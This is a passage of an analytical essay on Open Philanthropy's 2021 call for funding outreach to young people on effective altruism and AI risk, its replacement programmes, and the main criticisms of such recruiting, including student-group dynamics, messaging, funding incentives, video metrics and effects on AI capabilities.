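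Open Philanthropy didn't explain either exit when it described the grants. The Good Ventures decision was probably the cause, given the timing, Moskovitz's remarks about rationalists, and both camps' origins in the rationality movement. There is less reason to think that the funder had turned against teaching teenagers, since the Eon contest, which was also open to high school students, had received a further grant only that March.

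ESPR survived, and in its applicant FAQ it names Carina Initiatives as its funder and says that the camps remain free. FABRIC scheduled the 2026 camp for late July in Somerset, England, and the third edition of a camp on AI and reasoning for August. If another funder would have stepped in at any time, Open Philanthropy's millions made less difference to ESPR than they seem to have. More likely, the years of support gave the camp a record that a new funder could judge, and the final grant gave it time to find that funder.

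Good Ventures softened its position in October 2025. Open Philanthropy added a note to its announcement saying that Good Ventures would now consider work on digital minds, a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy and a few smaller areas, including research on the very long-run future. The note did not mention rationality programmes or camps. Open Philanthropy did not consider the shift a huge change, because it was by then working with more donors and wanted to hear about promising projects whether or not they suited Good Ventures.

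### The two replacements

Open Philanthropy replaced the 2021 call with two programmes before it became Coefficient Giving. One funds work that builds capacity to deal with risks from transformative AI, by which it means AI that changes civilisation at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Coefficient Giving's *Funding for programs and events on global catastrophic risk, effective altruism* describes the other.

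| | 2021 call | Transformative AI | Programmes and events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Longtermism, effective altruism, rationality, catastrophic risks | Transformative AI and its risks | Effective altruism, catastrophic risks, biosecurity, forecasting and others |
| People | Gifted people aged 15 to 25; large audiences for content | Newcomers and people already in the field, from any profession | People at any stage of a career |
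| Forms | Camps, scholarships, workshops, books, videos, courses and others | Training, events, groups, content, career advice, shared workspaces and others | Fellowships, courses, conferences, retreats and similar |
| Intended time to a decision | Two months for a first reply | Eight weeks | Three months |

AI was one of several subjects in the 2021 call and now has its own programme, with fifteen hypothetical examples of projects. They include a retreat for law students, a conference for economists and a meetup for mid-career professionals in London, but none is for school pupils. The programme's description does not use the word "longtermism", and applicants can justify a project entirely in terms of AI.

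This looks more like recruiting for a profession than spreading a philosophy. The aim of the 2021 call was for gifted teenagers to take up a set of ideas and eventually find careers that fitted them. An engineer who takes a short course to move into information security already has a career, and she can start protecting AI models without holding any view about the distant future. Results should come much sooner and be easier to check, by seeing whether she changed jobs.

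The programmes-and-events call keeps more of the 2021 call's scope. Its examples of past grants include Condor Camp, a summer programme for Brazilian students interested in existential risk, and the EA Global conferences. But it covers activities that people take part in, and no longer books, magazines or videos. Someone making a documentary about AI can apply to the AI programme, but a popular book about longtermism, or a Portuguese translation of one, doesn't fit either call very well. Both would have fit the 2021 call.

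Anyone whose project would have qualified in 2021 but fits neither successor programme can use the Coefficient Giving team's general application. In 2026 both programmes are open until further notice, and Coefficient Giving assesses applications as they arrive. For an event about AI, it prefers the AI form but says the choice is unlikely to affect the outcome.

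## The objections and the replies

Critics have mostly written about outreach in general or about other programmes Open Philanthropy funded, and rarely about the 2021 call itself. Their arguments are still relevant to the call because it relied on the same methods: camps, student groups, free books and money for gifted young people.

### Young people and selection

Bergal and Zabel raised the first objection themselves, writing that a programme could harm young people by putting them in environments where they had bad experiences. They gave no examples, but a residential camp for 16-year-olds in a foreign city carries obvious risks. They referred applicants for optional advice to the community health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the movement's groups and conferences. The call contained no safeguarding rules, though Open Philanthropy may have asked for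 some before it paid a grant.

Adam Steinberg, commenting under the call in November 2021, objected that it was heavily geared towards university-bound students at elite schools and elite students elsewhere. He argued that people in other jobs, both white-collar and blue-collar, could also use these ideas at work, in their giving and when they vote, and that charities need staff at many levels. The case for selecting such students rests on Todd's point that a few exceptional people account for much of the movement's value. Who is right depends on the aim. A research field may need only a few thousand specialists, but a democracy that has to decide what to do about AI needs informed voters, and a camp for Olympiad medallists does little to inform them.

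A more damaging argument is that this kind of recruiting selects the wrong students. Theo Hawking (2022), in *Bad omens in current community building*, argued that university effective altruism groups were driving away the people the movement most needed. Organisers tried to produce "highly engaged" members, who are easy to count. Hawking imagined two students at an introductory session. Alice has met plenty of persuasive people with strange ideas, so she disputes the premises. The organisers thank her and carry on as if she hadn't spoken. Bob is a bit aimless, would secretly like somebody to tell him what to do, and is thrilled by the session. An organiser who wants more engaged members will spend the next hour with Bob. Since recruits go on to run the groups, the movement gradually fills up with people like Bob and gets worse at noticing its own mistakes.

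The evidence for this is anecdotal, but it concerns people whom Open Philanthropy's surveys left out. Hawking had known about effective altruism for years before university. The local group there offered walks and career advice from committee members, which felt like the approach of a student religious group, so Hawking stayed away. Hawking came round to effective altruism later through friends, and thought this would have happened sooner without the group. Other students disliked it when organisers read from scripts or turned out to be keeping records of private conversations. *University EA groups need fixing* describes a student who attended a retreat where nearly everyone said that AI safety was the most important cause. The student went home a longtermist, but felt "duped" after several months of rereading the movement's critics.

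James, who worked for the Global Challenges Project, which runs student workshops on existential risk, accepted nearly all of Hawking's advice but not the diagnosis. James replied that most student groups were small, chaotic and "not very good at optimising for anything in particular", and that their organisers had a few hours a week and talked to Bob because it was easier. If so, the remedy might be more money for student groups, so that somebody has time for Alice. Hawking's account is a reason against this, since a group that is good at producing converts does more damage as it grows. *Potential pitfalls in university EA community building* (2023), the text of a conference talk, takes the middle position that groups can be extremely valuable but zealous or cliquish ones can do net harm.

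In July 2023 the Washington Post reported on student organisers funded by Open Philanthropy, in a story that the Anchorage Daily News reprinted as *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023). AI safety groups had formed on about 20 campuses in a year and a half. Many of their leaders held an Open Philanthropy fellowship that paid undergraduates up to $80,000 a year, plus up to $100,000 for the group's expenses. The Post put Open Philanthropy's total spending on AI safety talent at nearly half a billion dollars, including think tanks and research. The 2021 call's grants come to about 1% of that, so the criticism applies mainly to the wider programme.

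Timnit Gebru, who used to co-lead Google's work on ethical AI, told the Post that the conversation had been "hijacked". She and other critics wanted attention for harms that AI was already causing, such as racist algorithms in mortgage lending. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, replied that those harms deserved a robust response, but that they and the catastrophic risks both came from systems that don't behave as their programmers intended. He added that other people were neglecting the catastrophic risks because those risks seemed speculative. His point about neglect is stronger than his point about a shared cause, because a lender's algorithm can discriminate while doing exactly what the lender wanted.

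The Post's reporting also partly supports Hawking. Gabriel Mukobi, who helped start Stanford's AI safety group, had written that it would prioritise students and avoid approaching AI professors who didn't share its outlook. Those professors were best placed to find faults in the arguments. Paul Edwards, who taught a Stanford class on human extinction, complained that online forums were taking the place of expert review. But he had also come to think that universities should make room for AI safety, and Stanford's computer science department was about to offer an ordinary course on alignment.

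### Careless messages

Bergal and Zabel warned that content that misstated the ideas or presented them carelessly could alienate people who would otherwise have been sympathetic. The Centre for Effective Altruism had worried about this for years. Kerry Vaughan (2017), in *The fidelity model of spreading ideas*, distinguished ways of spreading an idea by how much of its nuance they are likely to preserve. In a long conversation, a speaker can correct a misunderstanding immediately. A slogan reaches more people but loses the qualifications, and effective altruism is a set of connected ideas that depend on them.

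The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Models of Community Building* describes the danger more precisely by separating awareness of ideas from goodwill towards them. A popular but crude video can raise awareness while lowering goodwill. Anyone who later makes the case, however carefully, faces an audience that has already decided against it.

Caution has a downside too, because people who never hear an idea can't act on it. The risk also varies with the idea. Someone who half understands the case for giving to effective charities will probably still do some good, but a partial understanding of AI risk may lead someone to conclude that they should build powerful AI before anyone worse does.

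The call's preference for promoting existing work was a sensible answer, since people who read the original book get the author's own caveats. But promoting a book also exposes a project to damage from its author's reputation. Mukobi's group stopped giving away *Superintelligence* after an old racist message by its author, Nick Bostrom, resurfaced in January 2023.

Zabel also thought that many recruiters underrated the need to work on the causes themselves and risked putting people off with clumsy or inaccurate explanations. This is one reason to doubt that outreach can grow much faster than the number of people who know the subject well.

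### Money and motives

In *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics*, published seven months before FTX collapsed, George Rosenfeld (2022) described two ways generous funding could backfire. Outsiders often saw the spending as wasteful and self-serving, which could put off the people who minded waste most. And once a belief in longtermism brings jobs, travel and grants, people have a reason to hold it whether or not it is true. Rosenfeld also feared that the movement would come to depend on the judgement of a few grantmakers, but thought the spending was probably very good overall.

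The objection applies to the call's hypothetical $20,000 scholarship. An application essay can show that a student understands the ideas, but not whether she would find them as convincing without the money. She may not know that herself.

Supporters of the spending can point to people for whom money removed an obstacle. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Bergal that a personal grant had left him with "no excuse" for not trying AI safety work, because his worries about money and a stable career no longer seemed so important. Aric Floyd, who presents the YouTube channel AI in Context, remembered how expensive Icecone, a 2022 workshop on AI risk, must have been. He called the resources spent on each guest "kind of absurd" and took them as a sign that it was worth his while in particular to think about the subject. He left feeling that he should do something about AI with his life. Bergal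 counts this as a success, and Floyd has since helped to make a video that reached a very large audience. Rosenfeld could fairly cite the same case for the other side, because the amount a host spends on guests isn't evidence about the risk from AI.

A funder that worries too much about appearances can also miss good projects. Zabel wrote in 2022 that "reputational concerns" had sometimes made her slow to argue for grants that might well go badly. This was two years before Good Ventures withdrew from several causes.

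### Impressive figures

Zabel's larger worry was that her team would come to favor projects with measurable results. Grantmakers win approval by reporting impressive results, so they are drawn to projects with huge audiences or famous names. She feared that these would displace the work her team believed in most when it was "most reflective", which tended to be more targeted help for a few exceptionally promising people. She expected the temptation to grow as she hired more staff and had to rely on metrics instead of her own knowledge of each project.

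A 2025 attempt to compare video makers is a good test of this worry. Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, worked out how much viewing time each channel had produced per dollar, counting the makers' unpaid time as a cost. They then adjusted the minutes for quality:

quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

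Qa is the value of the audience. A person picked at random from the world scores 1, and people with more influence or talent score higher. Qf is how well a minute of the video conveys an important message, compared with a minute of an average Robert Miles video. Qm runs from −1 to 1 and measures how far the message agrees with what the rater wants to spread.

The formula's result for *Writing Doom*, a 27-minute film about superintelligence, depends heavily on an opinion about who watched it. The film had 507,000 views. If the average viewer watched a third of it, people spent about 4.6 million minutes on it, and if it cost the $20,000 that it won as a prize, each dollar bought 228 minutes. If its viewers are typical of the world (Qa = 1), its minutes are half as good as Miles's (Qf = 0.5) and its message is exactly right (Qm = 1), the adjusted figure is 114 minutes per dollar. If Qa is instead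 12, the value Abramovitch chose for Miles's audience, the figure rises to about 1,370.

Abramovitch and Chen found that good channels produced 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar, while paying people the average global wage to watch would buy about 10 unadjusted minutes per dollar. But the data were questionable, as were the weights. Miles said that they had overstated his funding and left out his most-watched videos, and that he was at least 12 times as cost-effective as they had estimated. Chen replied that the cost was meant to include the value of Miles's time. Michaël Trazzi, who posts clips on TikTok, recalculated his score as 389 instead of 18. The ranking also depended on the unit. When a reader, Michael Dickens, ranked the channels by views per dollar, Trazzi's short clips came first by a wide margin.

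The formula also leaves out what viewers do after the video ends. In *Rethinking the Impact of AI Safety Videos*, Trazzi argued that viewing time is the wrong measure if the aim is for people to act. For example, a little-known channel called Siliconversations urged viewers to email their political representatives about AI, and about 80,000 views led to more than 2,000 emails, or at least one for every 40 views. A video by the much larger channel Rational Animations, made with the same campaign group, had 1.4 million views and, he believed, produced far fewer emails. He conceded that counting emails would also be short-sighted, because a video may be the first step in a career change that takes years.

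Other measures better reflect the purpose of outreach. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to inform the public, said that the group surveys its audiences and that on average 22% were lastingly persuaded that AI is an existential risk. The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) estimates how many quality-adjusted years of research a prize or workshop will eventually lead to. This is much closer to the call's purpose, but it requires forecasting people's careers, whereas viewing figures can simply be downloaded from YouTube.

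Abramovitch and Chen were modest about their results and did not think they should cause large shifts in funding. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators*, which offers twenty places on a paid three-month course, is less modest. It opens with the claim that a dollar buys about 120 viewer-minutes, under a heading about "attention arbitrage". Chen had mentioned the possibility of such a fellowship when he introduced the estimate to readers of Manifund, which raises money for AI safety videos. The fellowship may be very good, but Zabel feared this kind of pitch, in which a large number that is easy to obtain replaces a small one that matters.

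It is harder to tell whether her own team gave in to the temptation. Open Philanthropy gave at least $2.8 million to Rational Animations, which had the most views of any channel in the comparison but came eighth in viewing time per dollar. The funder may have been impressed by the big audience, or it may have cared about the quality of the films rather than getting viewing time at the lowest cost.

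### Longtermism or AI risk

The call put effective altruism and longtermism first. Outreach could instead start with AI, which requires no theory about future generations. If a student thinks there is a 1% chance that AI kills everyone, the expected loss is about 80 million living people.

In 2022 Mukobi advertised an AI safety seminar at Stanford with an email that mentioned neither effective altruism nor longtermism. It presented a choice between a world free of disease and poverty and one in which humanity was extinct or powerless. By the following summer about 100 students had completed the group's courses. Stephen Luby, who taught the extinction class with Edwards, agreed that nobody had to "drink the EA Kool-Aid" to be worried about AI. By 2023 many people who ran effective altruist organisations also thought that most AI safety outreach should leave out their movement's ideas.

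The longer route still has some advantages. People who have learned to compare causes can change course when the facts change, and they have a reason to work on extinction instead of nearer problems. Edwards had expected his students to worry about AI-powered surveillance and autonomous weapons, which he called "ultraserious", and a student with no interest in the far future might sensibly agree with him. But people can take the direct route without accepting a contested philosophy, so it avoids much of what repelled Hawking's friends.

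Events have largely settled the practical question. Bergal observed in 2026 that before 2023, many more of the people doing useful AI safety work had come to it through effective altruism, and that newcomers now more often come to AI safety directly. Much of the evidence behind the 2021 call therefore concerns a route that fewer people now take.

### Whether the recruits help

Even successful recruiting might make things worse, because people who learn that AI will be enormously powerful may go and build it. According to the Post, Open Philanthropy wanted young people to join the top AI companies and press for change from inside.

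Readers of Bergal's 2026 essay argued over how large this effect is. According to figures one reader quoted, 49% of former MATS participants were in jobs or internships in AI alignment or control, 29% were doing alignment research independently, and 1.4% were working on AI capabilities (making systems more powerful). That is about three people in capabilities for every hundred employed in safety. Someone writing on behalf of MATS gave a higher ratio from later data, one person in capabilities for every eight in safety.

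Even the worse ratio may be acceptable, because safety is the smaller field. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, a programme that sends 500 people to each field increases capabilities research by 5% and safety research by 50%. But this argument depends on what counts as safety research. Another reader pointed out that work which makes today's systems behave well can speed up AI development without solving the problem for much more capable systems. The MATS figures would count a person doing that work as a safety researcher, whatever its effect.

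One reader went further and suggested that early outreach about AI risk had led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, in which case outreach had probably done great harm so far. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought it quite plausible that the overall effect was negative. But he said that anyone who blames outreach for the companies must also credit it with the movement that has tried for years to understand the danger. Bergal agreed with that reasoning and was more optimistic. She thought that without the movement, the world would have gained little time and would be facing the same risks "more blindly". She added that so much money and talent now goes into AI for other reasons that new outreach can hardly speed it up.

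Habryka's main complaint was that some outreach undoes the good that other outreach does. He was most suspicious of programmes that send people to places where they are rewarded for building more powerful AI or gaining power for themselves, and he favoured those that put people in a position to help others understand what is happening. A funder could apply this distinction to each grant, which is more useful than judging outreach as a whole.

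Another objection concerns what recruits give up. One reader had met dozens of people with experience in areas such as public health who seemed to feel pressure to move into AI, whatever their skills. A defender of the work replied that AI safety also needs managers, recruiters and operations staff, and knew two doctors from public health who were doing exceptional work on AI risk. Two good examples don't show that the typical move is worthwhile. People who make the multiplier argument also tend to leave out the value of the career a recruit gives up.

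New recruits may also have too little time to become useful. A reader who expected AI to outperform top human experts by 2028 guessed that half of the people starting in AI safety over the next year would never catch up with AI as researchers. He would already put less into the early stages of recruitment. Another reader answered that most of the good done in AI safety comes from helping people understand the situation, and very little from research. The first conceded that his argument was much weaker for policy and communications. Bergal replied that many people, including some university students, do useful work within a year of getting involved. She accepted that short timelines count somewhat against outreach to high school students, which weakens the case for the half of the 2021 call that started at age 15. Someone who went to a camp at 16 in the summer of 2022 is now 20 or 21.

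Bergal listed ways in which outreach can do harm, including by giving power to people who then do damage, and she named Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX. Her best guess was that the good had substantially outweighed the bad. She presented this as an overall impression, did not set out the evidence, and invited doubters to discuss it with her in person. She may well be right, but she gave sceptics no reason to change their minds.

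### Where the two sides part

One disagreement is about how many people student groups put off for every person they recruit, and whether those people would have made better researchers or critics than the recruits. The people put off never appear in the funder's surveys, but a funder could begin to answer these factual questions by tracking down people who came to one meeting and never returned.

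People also disagree about whether it helps to have more people who worry about AI risk in and around the AI companies. Some think the companies will build powerful AI in any case, so they want as many careful people there as possible. Others see these recruits as part of the problem because their talent and respectability help the companies go faster. Better statistics on where people end up won't resolve this, because the two sides disagree about whether a job at an AI company is a good outcome.

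They also differ over who should judge. *If EA Community-Building Could Be Net-Negative, What Follows?* suggests that effective altruists may be bad judges of their own recruiting, and that large funders should consider supporting it for limited periods, so that projects have to persuade others to support them. ESPR has since found other backers, though not by choice. Bergal's team relies mainly on its own knowledge of the field, and Zabel's warning about numbers gives it a defensible reason to do so. But outsiders can't check judgements that nobody can measure.
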